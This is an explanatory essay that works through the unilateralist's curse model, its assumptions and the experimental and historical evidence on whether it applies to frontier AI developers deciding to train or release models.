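# The unilateralist's curse and frontier AI: which of the model's assumptions fail, and what follows

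## The model and what it assumes

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take harmful steps too often when any one member can act alone on its own estimate of a step's value. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or careless, because some members overestimate the value and others underestimate it, and the member with the highest estimate decides for everyone. The name and the mathematics come from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), a philosophy paper with examples ranging from virology to surprise parties. Other writers have since applied the idea to the companies that build the most advanced AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), for example, argues that the curse would trouble these companies "even if firms were purely altruistic". Whether the result applies to them depends on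 the model's assumptions.

One of the original cases is geoengineering. Suppose that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet substantially by releasing sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation weighs the idea separately. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the downsides and goes ahead. The average global temperature falls by almost 1° despite the nineteen refusals. The twentieth nation may be right, in which case the world benefits. But if the program is harmful, twenty separate assessments give twenty chances for a nation to misjudge it badly enough to go ahead.

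Bostrom and colleagues also give historical cases, which are uneven as evidence. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia, expecting little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The damage is plain, but nothing in the story shows that other settlers had considered doing the same and decided against it. Until the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep the secret. Then the staff of the *Progressive*, a magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was fueling the Cold War. The governments' restraint is clear enough, but it is hard to say whether publication did any harm.

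In AI, the members of the group are developers, meaning companies or state bodies able to build systems at or near the frontier, the capability level of the most advanced existing model. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers the five with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) and counts the leading Chinese developers as frontier developers in principle. Each developer decides whether to train a larger model, use it internally, release it, and publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run a copy. Developers increasingly use models internally to automate AI research, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026). A developer can take one of these steps without taking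 the next. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have models more capable than their public ones, some of them deemed too sensitive to release, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026).

### The chance that somebody acts

The model has N agents, here AI developers, all considering the same step. The step's true value to everyone, V*, is positive if the step would make the world better and negative if it would make the world worse. No developer can observe V*. Each has only an estimate, V* + d, where d is a random error drawn independently for each developer from the same distribution. A naive developer takes the step if and only if its own estimate is positive.

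Getting from there to a probability takes one more symbol. F(x) is the chance that an error comes out at x or lower. Now take a harmful step, so that V* is below zero. A developer holds back if V* + d is zero or less, which is the same as saying that d is no larger than −V*: the error is too small to hide the harm. The chance of that is F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, the chances multiply, and all N developers hold back with probability F(−V*)^N. In every other case somebody acts. So the chance that the harmful step happens is

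P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

The five-developer example assumes that the true value is −1 and that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The unit is arbitrary, but it matters that the harm is about as large as a typical error. F(1) is 0.841, so a lone developer holds back 84% of the time and goes ahead 16% of the time. With five developers, each exactly as competent as the lone one, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.841 to the fifth power, or 0.42, so the step goes ahead 58% of the time.

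The chance rises quickly with the first few developers, from 29% for two to 40% for three and 49.9% for four. (Bostrom and colleagues write that it passes 50% at four, but it is still slightly below.) For twenty, the number of nations in the geoengineering case, it is 97%. In an endnote to an earlier version, the working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas prove that the chance keeps rising toward certainty as N grows, unless errors have a maximum size and the harm exceeds it. In that case no developer can make a large enough error, however many there are.

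How bad the step is makes as much difference as the number of developers. With the same bell curve of errors, the chances of the step going ahead are these:

| True value of the step | One developer | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% |
| +0.5 | 69% | 99.7% |
| +1 | 84% | 99.99% |

Naive developers mostly avoid disasters, because only an enormous error would make one look beneficial. They take mildly harmful steps nearly every time, but these do little damage. For five developers, the expected loss (the chance of a step being taken times the harm it does) is greatest when the step's value is very close to −1, so the five-developer example is near the worst case. These results depend on the thin tails of the normal distribution. If very large errors are more common than it allows, developers will take terrible steps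 more often than the top rows suggest.

The bottom two rows show why the paper focuses almost entirely on harmful steps. The group misses a good step only if every member underrates it enough to pass it up. At a true value of +1, the chance that all five developers do so is about one in ten thousand, whereas a lone developer would pass up the same step 16% of the time. Extra developers therefore reduce missed opportunities, which offsets part of the damage. Going from one developer to five adds 16 percentage points to the chance that a +1 step is taken and 42 points to the chance that a −1 step is taken. If every step were worth either +1 or −1, more than about 73% of them would have to be good for the world to do better with five naive developers than with one.

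The same logic produces the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize's value and so tends to overpay. Bostrom and colleagues also contrast their result with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about group decisions. As a group grows, the average of its members' independent estimates approaches the truth, while the highest estimate tends to rise further above it. In the five-developer example, the average estimate is positive only about 1% of the time, while the highest estimate is +0.16 on average. Together the developers nearly always have enough information to reject the step, but they never pool it.

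Most of the paper's remedies let an estimate other than the highest one decide. Its general rule, the principle of conformity, is that anyone acting for the common good in such a situation should become less likely to act alone, to the point where the curse would disappear if everyone did the same. In the five-developer example, pooling all the evidence cuts the chance of the harmful step from 58% to about 1%, and a majority vote cuts it to 3%. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest member decide, cuts it to the lone developer's 16%. Each member can also demand a higher estimate before acting, which requires no communication.

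### Seven assumptions

The 58% depends on everything in the following table.

| Assumption | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | One developer's misjudgment tells you nothing about whether the others have misjudged too. |
| Errors of equal typical size | Every developer is as good, or as bad, at judging the step as every other. |
| One value whoever acts | The step does the same good or harm no matter which developer takes it. |
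| A yes-or-no choice, with one developer enough | The step either happens or does not, and any single developer can make it happen. |
| A shared goal | Every developer wants the step to happen only if it is good for everyone. |
| No knowledge of others' judgments | No developer knows what the others think of the step. |
| Action on one's own estimate | Each developer goes ahead when its own estimate is positive, without asking what the others' restraint implies. |

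Most of these assumptions are visible in the formula. The exponent N comes from independence, since only independent probabilities multiply in that way. There is a single F because all the developers' errors have the same spread, and a single V* because it makes no difference who acts. The formula subtracts from 1 because the step happens unless everybody abstains. The cutoff at zero, which puts −V* inside the brackets, comes from the shared goal and each developer's reliance on its own estimate. The formula has no symbol for the developers' ignorance of each other's judgments, but it reflects that ignorance by leaving the others' estimates out of each developer's decision.

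Some of these assumptions are easy to confuse. A shared goal does not guarantee "one value whoever acts". Five developers could all care only about humanity's good and still differ in how safely they would carry out the same step, so its value would depend on who took it. Knowing what rivals think is also different from taking it into account. A developer might know that four others had rejected a step and go ahead because it trusts its own analysis more. Or it might know nothing of their reasoning and still take their inaction as a warning.

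The fourth assumption also has a reverse case, in which any one member can block a step, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can with its veto. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a version of the same problem in which the most pessimistic member decides and the group does too little. A treaty that enters into force only when every signatory ratifies it has the same weakness. So a rule that gives every member a veto would stop the harmful steps but also block many worthwhile ones.

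### What the authors concede

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg acknowledged that real cases would break several of these assumptions, but they did so mostly in endnotes. That is perhaps why people who cite the curse seldom repeat the caveats.

Of the paper's concessions, the one about independence bears most directly on the arithmetic. Bostrom and colleagues write in the working paper that, in actual cases, the other agents will probably have different priors (the beliefs they held before looking at the evidence) and information that is not independent, and that nobody may be sure how many agents there are. The remark comes from a passage about how cautious an ideally rational agent should be, but it matters just as much for the basic formula, which multiplies probabilities on the assumption that they are independent. They add that a model could include all this but would be far more complex.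 They did not build that model, so the paper does not show how far the 58% would move.

The paper treats self-interest as a separate source of error. A self-interested agent can act against the common good because its interest diverges from everyone else's or because it overestimates what it stands to gain. In the first case, a developer that profits from a step it correctly believes to be harmful has misjudged nothing, and sharing evidence with its rivals would not stop it. The paper claims that the curse would remain even if all such motives vanished, which is compatible with self-interest causing most of the harm in a particular industry.

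The model also assumes that errors are symmetric, as likely to be too low as too high. If optimism pushes the typical estimate above the true value, harmful action becomes more likely, but the working paper calls this unrelated to the curse. For example, if each developer's estimate runs one unit too high on average, even a lone developer takes a step with a true value of −1 half the time. A general bias toward pessimism could offset some of the curse, and in intermediate cases the two might balance fairly well. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that such cases are rare, and point out that as long as large errors remain possible, adding agents still raises the chance that someone goes ahead.

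The curse is sharpest for steps that nobody can undo and milder for the rest, as the paper's main text acknowledges. Reversible steps are still a problem because undoing a mistake uses up resources, the harm may arrive before anyone notices it, and agents who disagree may keep reinstating and reversing the same step. The formula has no term for any of this. P is the chance that somebody takes the step, and it is the same 58% whether the step lasts a week or forever. Reversibility changes how bad the mistake is, so it has to enter through V* or through a model in which agents choose more than once.

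The most uncomfortable concession is that much of what now counts as progress might never have happened if people had always followed the principle of conformity. The working paper gives the example of Galileo, who on this principle should arguably have listened to the Church, and concedes that this implication is embarrassing. The published version uses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. One reply is that successful mavericks are easier to remember than failed ones. Another is that the people who should have had a vote on Ellsberg's decision may have included the public, not just those with security clearances.

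Their more substantial reply is that other forces, such as deference to authority, may have held people back so strongly that the curse brought the total amount of unilateral action closer to the right level. This defends the theory but weakens the advice, because removing the curse in a field where those forces still operate could make matters worse. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that they still operate much in science, where honors and prizes now go to whoever is original or first, and they conclude that the curse may be more dangerous there today than ever.

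## The view that the curse applies to AI developers much as it stands

On the simplest view, the curse applies when members of a group judge differently and any one of them can act alone, even if the other assumptions are only roughly true. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, a blog post, requires only that its conditions for the curse, including shared goals and the power to act alone, be "met near enough".

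This tolerance has good mathematical support. Whether or not errors are correlated or equal in size, the chance that at least one of five developers takes a harmful step is at least as high as the chance that the most willing one does. It is higher if another developer would sometimes go ahead when that one holds back. If one member of the five-developer example had perfect judgment and never took a harmful step, the step would still go ahead 50% of the time, compared with 58% before. The argument does not establish how large the effect is. If all five made almost identical mistakes, harmful steps would be barely more common than with a single developer.

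Judgments about advanced AI differ. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) quotes Richard Sutton, a leading AI scientist, who holds that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that humans should not resist it. At the other extreme, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, have signed a public warning about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work. This evidence is limited because none of the three runs a frontier developer. Sutton may also disagree with the others about what is worth wanting, and the model covers only disagreement about what will happen.

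Few developers may have the power to act alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the first superintelligence project would need so many resources that only wealthy states with control over AI companies, data centers and chip plants could attempt it. But the curse applies even with few developers, since in the model a second developer already nearly doubles the chance of the harmful step. The power to act alone can also do good. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a "flipside" of the curse, in which one state works out how to make advanced AI pursue the goals its makers intend and shares the method, and other states probably adopt it. But those states would have to choose to adopt the method, whereas a harmful step would affect them whatever they chose.

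### Where society already has brakes

If the curse is this easy to trigger, it should be everywhere, yet much of the time nothing terrible seems to come of it. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, tried to explain why. He accepted the theory, which he said "has the advantage of being true", and asked where it matters in practice.

In one of Armstrong's examples, a researcher searching by computer for new medicines finds a molecule that looks promising against malaria, but the search also flags possible side effects. Many others are running similar searches, so the researcher may simply be the most optimistic of them. Armstrong thinks the molecule should almost certainly go forward anyway, because the later stages of drug development exist largely to find side effects and dangers. In the model's terms, one optimist can no longer cause the harmful step alone. If a later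 check stopped 95% of harmful steps in the five-developer example, the 58% would fall to about 3%.

The curse is tolerable in markets for a different reason. Markets depend on people who pursue ideas that most others consider worthless, and most of those ideas really are worthless. An entrepreneur should therefore take the curse as a warning about the odds of success, but it doesn't follow that society would be better off if entrepreneurs stopped trying. Armstrong thinks many institutions, including courts, politics and academia, similarly get decent results from people whose individual judgment is biased or wrong.

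Armstrong's third brake is the treaty. Most cities could afford to start cooling the planet with sulfate aerosols, but he finds it very unlikely that one would do so over the objections of the rest of the world. He says states handle such matters through long and tedious negotiations, until every powerful party at least grudgingly accepts the result. As they negotiate, they share information and compare estimates of the benefits, which is roughly what "The Unilateralist's Curse" recommends. He bases this judgment on experience with matters like pollution, but names no case in which a treaty stopped a particular country from acting alone.

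All of these brakes developed in response to past problems, so Armstrong expects them to fail where there have been few past problems to learn from. He identifies three such areas.

The first is tail risk, a small chance of an extremely bad outcome. Such disasters are rare and memories of them fade, so societies prepare badly. Armstrong's example is gain-of-function research on flu, in which scientists give viruses new abilities in order to study them. When critics objected, the researchers pointed to internal reviews, reviews by scientists with similar priorities and the general value of knowledge. These are reasonable safeguards for ordinary research, but nobody designed them for the escape of a pandemic virus. Tail risks also leave little data, so estimates depend heavily on theory, and people with different theories reach very different estimates. The formula supports his point, since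 doubling the typical error in the five-developer example raises the chance of the harmful step from 58% to 84%.

Armstrong's second area is under-regulated activity. In the 1920s governments had no effective way to catch pollution, so they didn't prevent the damage from leaded gasoline. Armstrong concludes that its inventor should have been much more careful. The same applies to a company today if it knows that its regulator is corrupt, incompetent or under the industry's influence.

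New technologies are the third, since governments seldom regulate them in advance and rarely do it well. A small company's harmful product can be banned later, but a giant such as Google or Apple can release one to a huge number of people at once, and if the product proves popular, a ban becomes unlikely. Armstrong says such a company shouldn't rely on its own naive first judgment, though he doesn't say it should never launch.

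Future AI, he wrote, belongs to all three areas at once. He explicitly excluded the AI of 2016.

Researchers can sometimes restrain a new technology before it causes a disaster, at least when they are willing to stop together. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. As Bostrom and colleagues recount, the pause held until a conference at Asilomar the following February produced guidelines.

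Armstrong's third condition also holds less fully in late 2026 than when he wrote. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a California law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Under both laws, the developer still makes the first judgment about whether a step is safe enough.

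National rules are also limited because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, the curse reappears among nations if everyone defers to national law. The nation with the most favorable view of the step is then the most likely to allow it. A treaty could prevent this, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lists the lack of ways to verify AI agreements among the obstacles to a joint moratorium on superintelligence. Armstrong's argument therefore still largely holds under the new rules, though they complicate it.

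### What people do when any one of them can act

*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* stresses, however, that the model's central result depends on irrational agents as well as on scattered judgments and the power to act alone. Rational agents would notice that their choice only matters when everyone else holds back, and would demand stronger evidence before acting. Whether the model describes real developers therefore depends partly on whether they reason this way.

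The best direct evidence comes from Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*. They studied situations in which several people shared a goal, any one of them could make an event happen, and they had different information about whether the event would serve the goal. Their real-world example is the horsepox virus. One team synthesized it and published the genome, so any other researchers who would have refrained for fear of helping bioterrorists could no longer keep that information from becoming public. Lewis and colleagues ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847. In some studies, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and in others laypeople played games for money.

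Their fifth experiment was one of the games. Baldava, in *Unilateralist* (2025), rebuilt it as a computer simulation for a course at the Santa Fe Institute. A reward is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens A unless at least one player insists on B. Each player gets a private hint that points to one box and has its own reliability, from 51% to 100%. Before seeing the hint, each player sets a threshold for how reliable a hint favoring B must be for them to insist on B.

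A player alone should follow any hint, since even a 51% hint is better than none. In a group, the players who stay silent provide evidence too. If nobody else insists on B, the others probably had weak hints or hints pointing to A, and the more of them there are, the more their silence counts. The best threshold therefore rises with the size of the group. People's thresholds hardly moved. Baldava approximates the experimental data with an average of about 76% in a group of three, plus a fortieth of a percentage point for each extra player. His rules imply the following results for a reward of one cent:

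| Players | Best threshold | Average threshold people set | Group wrongly opens B, best threshold | Group wrongly opens B, people's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 76% | 21% | 14% |
| 5 | 83% | 76% | 14% | 32% |
| 50 | 97% | 77% | 6% | 97% |

The last two columns give the chance of opening B when the reward is in A. A group of fifty players finds the reward 51% of the time, about as often as it would by tossing a coin, while the best threshold would raise this to 96%. With five players the loss is much smaller, 81% against 86%. Two players make the opposite mistake and are too cautious. These figures are a student's approximations for a single game, but they agree with the general pattern in the original study.

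Lewis and colleagues explain that pattern by two opposing tendencies. The first is to act whenever one's own information makes the event look slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. A naive developer does much the same. The second, responsibility aversion, is a reluctance to be the only person to blame if things go unexpectedly badly, and it leads people to pass up some events that look desirable. The first tendency is usually stronger, so people act too often. But responsibility aversion reduces the excess when only a few people can act and they know that the stakes are high.

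Other research supports the second tendency. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* describes experiments in which people were more likely to let someone else choose a reservation when it was for their boss than when it was for themselves. This was true whether or not the boss would find out who had chosen. Mary Steffel, one of the researchers, concludes that the mere prospect of feeling responsible for someone else's bad outcome is enough to make people hand over the choice.

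The exception is a problem for applying the curse to AI unchanged, because frontier AI seems to have few developers and high stakes. In Baldava's version, raising the reward from one cent to one dollar raises the average threshold by 4.4 points, which brings five players to about 80%, close to the best threshold of 83%. Even so, they wrongly open B 25% of the time. The rate would be 18% if all five used the average threshold, but people differ widely in how cautious they are, and the least cautious player causes most of these errors. A group of developers could have the same problem even if the typical developer were careful enough. We also can't tell from a one-dollar game how much more careful people become when the possible loss is a catastrophe.

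The evidence has not grown much since. Joshua Lewis (2025) still listed the study as a working paper in his CV that March. Baldava calls his simulation a "high-fidelity replication", but its simulated players follow thresholds fitted to the original data. It can show what those thresholds lead to, but not that a new group of people would choose them.

### From individuals to companies

The AI researchers in the study responded to scenarios as individuals. Their responses are some evidence of how people in the field think, but a developer's decision to train or release a model passes through managers, a board and often investors. A company may have much less responsibility aversion than the people in it.

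In *Moral transgressions by groups*, Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2021) had groups of three vote on whether to do something wrong. People voted for the act more often when it required more votes, even when their own vote was decisive. They were therefore not simply relying on the others to pass it, and seem to have felt that the guilt was shared. Ernesto Reuben of New York University Abu Dhabi and his colleagues found a similar effect among people who could send dishonest or unfavorable messages. Senders with a partner felt less guilty and considered the behavior more acceptable, provided the partner took an active part in the decision. A board member who votes on a release is in a similar position. *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual* gives the example of intelligence analysts who believed in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction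 and still cite the agreement among agencies as their best excuse.

These experiments concern acts that people already know to be wrong, whereas in the curse everyone means well. A board may also improve a company's judgment. If its members think independently and speak up, the company's estimate will be more accurate than any one member's, and the curse will be milder. It's hard to tell which effect is stronger, and none of these studies compares a board's decision with an individual's in a situation where any one group could act for all. Having investors makes a company's situation even less like the two-box game, where everyone wants the same box opened and nobody gains by being the one to open it.

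Rivals may weaken responsibility aversion most of all, because a developer that expects a competitor to take the step anyway won't feel solely responsible for it. Bostrom and colleagues give an example. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and produce an explosion of unprecedented power. He assumed that others were running similar experiments, and he resolved to tell nobody. After the war began, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which started the British atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

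## The view that the curse is weaker or less harmful than it looks

The 58% figure in the five-developer example assumes that no developer asks why the others have held back. Some writers think a developer that did ask would avoid the worst effects of the curse. Others doubt that the curse is much of a problem, because many people in history seem to have acted alone and turned out to be right.

### Reasoning from the decisive case

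*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies a 1998 result about juries by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer to the curse. Its setup is simpler than the bell-curve model. A step is equally likely to be good or bad, and all the developers want it to happen if it is good and not otherwise. Each developer gets a signal about whether the step is good, which the others can't see. In the version used here, each signal is right 75% of the time.

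Suppose that five developers each act whenever their signal is good, and that one of them has just received a good signal. If any of the others acts, the step happens anyway, so this developer's choice matters only if the other four all hold back, which means that all four had bad signals. Its own good signal cancels one of these. Each of the remaining three makes the odds three times worse, so the odds are 27 to 1 against the step. The developer should therefore hold back, even though its own evidence favors the step and nobody has told it anything. With fifteen developers, the odds are about 1.6 million to 1 against. With only two, the signals cancel and the developer has no reason to prefer either choice, so the argument needs at least three.

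Always acting on a good signal is therefore not an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own). Never acting isn't one either, because if everybody always held back, their restraint would carry no information. A good signal would then still be 75% likely to be right, and a developer who received one should go ahead.

The post's way out is for each developer to act on a good signal only some of the time. If the others act on most of their good signals, their silence is bad news and the developer should hold back. If they rarely act, their silence means little and it should go ahead. Somewhere in between, the two considerations balance. Call the chance of acting on a good signal a. When the step is good, any other developer stays silent with probability 1 − 0.75a, and when it is bad, with probability 1 − 0.25a. The developer's own good signal favors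 the step by 3 to 1, so the balance point is where

3 × [(1 − 0.75a) / (1 − 0.25a)]^(N−1) = 1

For fifteen developers this gives a value of about 15%. Other group sizes compare as follows:

| Developers | Chance that each acts on a good signal | Bad step goes ahead | Good step never happens | Majority vote gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 43% | 43% | 14% | 10% |
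| 15 | 15% | 43% | 18% | 2% |
| Very many | close to 0% | 42% | 19% | close to 0% |

Fifteen naive developers would take the bad step 99% of the time, so 43% is a large improvement, and the probability no longer approaches 100% as the group grows. But when good and bad steps are equally common, fifteen rational developers still choose wrongly about 30% of the time, while one developer deciding for everyone would be wrong only 25% of the time. The post calls rational unilateralists "still rather lousy" and recommends a majority vote.

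The large-group figures also depend heavily on the starting assumptions. If signals are right 90% of the time, a very large group takes 24% of bad steps and misses 8% of good ones. If signals are still right 75% of the time but the developers want to be 70% sure before the step happens, they take 12% of bad steps and miss 69% of good ones.

Part of the problem is that a yes-or-no signal doesn't distinguish a strong case from a weak one, so a developer can become more careful only by leaving more to chance. Real estimates come in degrees, which helps a great deal because a developer can require a higher estimate before acting. In auctions, a rational bidder avoids the winner's curse through bid shading, which means bidding what the item would be worth given that its own bid is the highest. Bostrom and colleagues work out the counterpart for the unilateralist's curse, a threshold above zero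 that a developer's estimate must exceed. If the true values of steps follow a bell curve centered on zero, with the same standard deviation of 1 as the errors, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four.

On the same assumptions, the threshold for five developers is about 1.13. It cuts the chance of the harmful step from 58% to about 8%. The developers would also miss a step worth +1 about 5% of the time, which naive developers would almost never do. A lone developer makes each mistake 16% of the time, so the group does better than any member would alone, even without communicating.

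### What the developers would have to know

Once a group adopts a careful strategy, individual members may have no reason to abandon it. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) considers agents who have the same preferences and the same chances of seeing any given piece of evidence, but who cannot communicate. It proves that the best strategy they can all share is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can improve the outcome by departing from it alone.

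When that strategy involves randomising, however, the equilibrium is weak, meaning an agent can change its odds of acting without making the expected outcome worse. One of the fifteen developers could do this by acting on every good signal, as long as the other fourteen kept to 15%. But if all fifteen did so, the chance of at least one acting when it shouldn't would return to 99%. Armstrong also notes that assigning agents different roles could plausibly do better. In the fifteen-developer case, letting one developer follow its signal while the rest never act would reduce the error rate from 30% to 25%.

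Thresholds are less fragile in this respect, but agents need to know a lot to set them. Each agent in the 2016 calculation knows how values and errors are distributed, that the errors are independent, and that everyone else is using the same threshold. It also has to know or estimate how many others there are. Mistakes about these things can make the harmful step more likely. If each of the five developers believed it had only one rival, it would use the two-agent threshold of 0.54, and the harmful step would go ahead 27% of the time instead of 8%. If four used the right threshold and the fifth were naive, the figure would be 21%. Even if the careful four never acted, it would still be 16%, the naive developer's own error rate.

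The argument also depends on a shared payoff, because a rival's restraint is evidence of harm only if the rival would have acted on a favorable estimate. A developer may refrain from training a larger model because it lacks the chips or sees no profit in it, and neither reason is much evidence about whether the model would be dangerous. The restraint of four rivals is also weaker evidence if they share most of their errors than if they judge independently.

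Bostrom and colleagues' calculation assumes that different people start from identical beliefs, though they doubted this was true. According to the LessWrong post, relaxing the assumption doesn't quite justify the naive rule, and the arithmetic supports this. To act on its own good signal against four bad ones, one of five developers would need to have been more than 96% sure beforehand that the step was good. A developer might have that much faith in its own technology, but ordinary differences in outlook would not be enough.

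### Whether anyone reasons this way

Most people find the decisive case hard to think about, which fits Lewis and colleagues' finding that people's thresholds barely rise with group size. Esponda and Vespa (2014) tested this directly with a voting experiment in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*. As *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) describes it, each participant voted red or blue alongside two computers, and the participant's vote mattered only when the computers disagreed. The computers followed rules that made blue the correct vote whenever that happened. Only 22% of participants voted this way when they couldn't see the computers' votes first, compared with 76% when they could.

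People can usually draw the right conclusion from others' behavior once they have seen it, but they struggle when they have to imagine that behavior. Esponda and Vespa found that these mistakes persisted despite experience and hints.

Ellis and Spiegler (2026), in *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking*, offer an explanation. In their model, people trace the implications of what they know for a step or two, but draw few or no further inferences from things they have only supposed. To correct for the curse, a developer has to suppose that its choice is decisive, infer that the others held back, infer from this that their estimates were low, and then lower its own. Each of these inferences depends on something it has only supposed. The model also fits the finding that bidders do better in open ascending-price auctions than in sealed-bid ones. This suggests that developers would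 handle the curse better if they could see their rivals' judgments, though they may not be able to.

Experiments on juries are more encouraging. When a jury must be unanimous to convict, any one juror can prevent a conviction, so each is like a unilateralist. A juror whose evidence points to innocence should sometimes vote guilty anyway, since the vote matters only if everyone else has voted to convict. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, ran juries of three and six people and found that a large fraction of jurors with such evidence did vote guilty. However, Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicted that juries would convict more innocent defendants under a unanimity rule than under a majority rule, and in the experiments they convicted fewer. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries, also reports that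 people vote strategically, but generally less than the theory predicts.

For AI, evidence about companies matters more than evidence about jurors. The LessWrong post cites a 2003 study of federal auctions by Hendricks and colleagues, in which firms were impressively rational about the winner's curse. This is probably the best reason to think that organizations can learn what individuals in a laboratory don't. But a firm that overpays at an auction bears the loss itself, and if it bids often, it can learn from its mistakes. A developer deciding whether to train a much more capable model has few earlier cases to learn from, and most of the harm could fall on other people.

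Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, doubts that AI companies would act on this kind of reasoning. He was discussing whether a company would agree to pause on condition that others did, which would require it to act on ambiguous evidence interpreted through game theory, and he writes that companies don't tend to do that. This is one researcher's judgment, without supporting data. But the decisive case is even more demanding than a conditional pause, because a company would have to overrule its own favorable assessment based on what its rivals' silence would mean in a situation that might never arise.

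Developers would avoid most of the curse if they communicated. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds limited communication among jurors to a model of jury voting and finds general conditions under which each juror can vote honestly. Under those conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule.

### The historical record

Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's “curse” is mostly good*, bases an objection on Bostrom and colleagues' concession that their principle might have held back progress. He argues that in most areas, acting alone has done far more good than harm. He cites Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Holocaust; Ignaz Semmelweis, who had doctors wash their hands; and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of an American missile attack to be a false alarm.

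Hornbein adds that much already discourages people from acting alone. People conform by reflex and are loyal to their friends, and dissenters risk anything from losing a promotion to execution. Finding a better way of doing things is also hard. He thinks a general rule of conformity would slow progress further, so people who want to stop an action should point to the specific harm it would do.

Few of Hornbein's examples are cases of the curse, so they damage the theory less than they seem to. Slaveholders and Nazis did not share Tubman's and Schindler's goals, so their opposition was no evidence that the rescues were a mistake. A commenter on his post makes a similar point about Ellsberg, whose colleagues were involved in the conduct that the Pentagon Papers exposed. Semmelweis did share a goal with other doctors, but washing hands in his own clinic did not impose the practice on other clinics.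 Petrov's case is closest to the reverse of the curse, in which one person can block a step. He used that position to help prevent something irreversible, so his example gives little support to letting the most optimistic person go ahead.

The theory also leads us to expect that many good things began with one person, because when many people can act, somebody nearly always takes a good step. The question is how many bad steps people also take. If every step in the five-developer example is worth either +1 or −1, naive developers do better than developers using the 1.13 threshold only if more than about 91% of steps are good. If Hornbein is right that the share of good steps is very high in most fields, developers in those fields should lower their thresholds, which also follows from the 2016 calculation once steps are worth more on average. His objection is about the kinds of steps people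 face, so it is strong against a blanket rule of conformity but much weaker against caution in a field where nobody knows the share of good steps.

Even if successful mavericks are easier to remember than unsuccessful ones, mavericks may still have done more good than harm overall. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the successes may have been more extreme but less frequent than the failures, and a few enormous successes could outweigh many small failures.

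Survivorship is a bigger problem for the record. If a unilateral step had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so any record that people can consult will lack the worst outcome. Even ignoring this, a clean record is weak evidence against rare disasters. If a thousand independent steps had passed without a catastrophe, the chance of one could still be as high as about 0.3% per step. At that rate, the steps would do more harm than good in expectation if a catastrophe were 400 times as bad as the average step is good.

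Commenters on the post disagree about whether technology has reached that point. One says that the curse is good "until it suddenly isn't". Another says that if one inventor hadn't built the machine gun, someone else would have built it slightly later, but that an invention today might end human history. A skeptic replies that people in every age could have said the same, and that bronze, iron and gunpowder were not disasters for humanity as a whole. The skeptic is right that people have often feared new technology without good reason, but none of those inventions could have killed everyone, so their record can't settle how to treat one that might. As Armstrong concludes, theory matters more where past experience is less useful.

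Bostrom and colleagues also replied that the curse may once have offset a tendency to defer too much. Hornbein answers that the pressures to conform still exist. That may be true for an employee who wants to leak a document, but it is harder to believe of an AI developer, which can attract money and talent by being the first to take a step.

One commenter raises a different worry, that conformity can make a group's judgment worse. If most people take their opinion from a single guru, their agreement is one opinion repeated, and a norm against dissent would discourage the independent thinking that could reveal the guru's mistakes. The commenter suggests that people think unilaterally and act multilaterally. The 2016 paper already uses nearly the same slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought," for one of its remedies.

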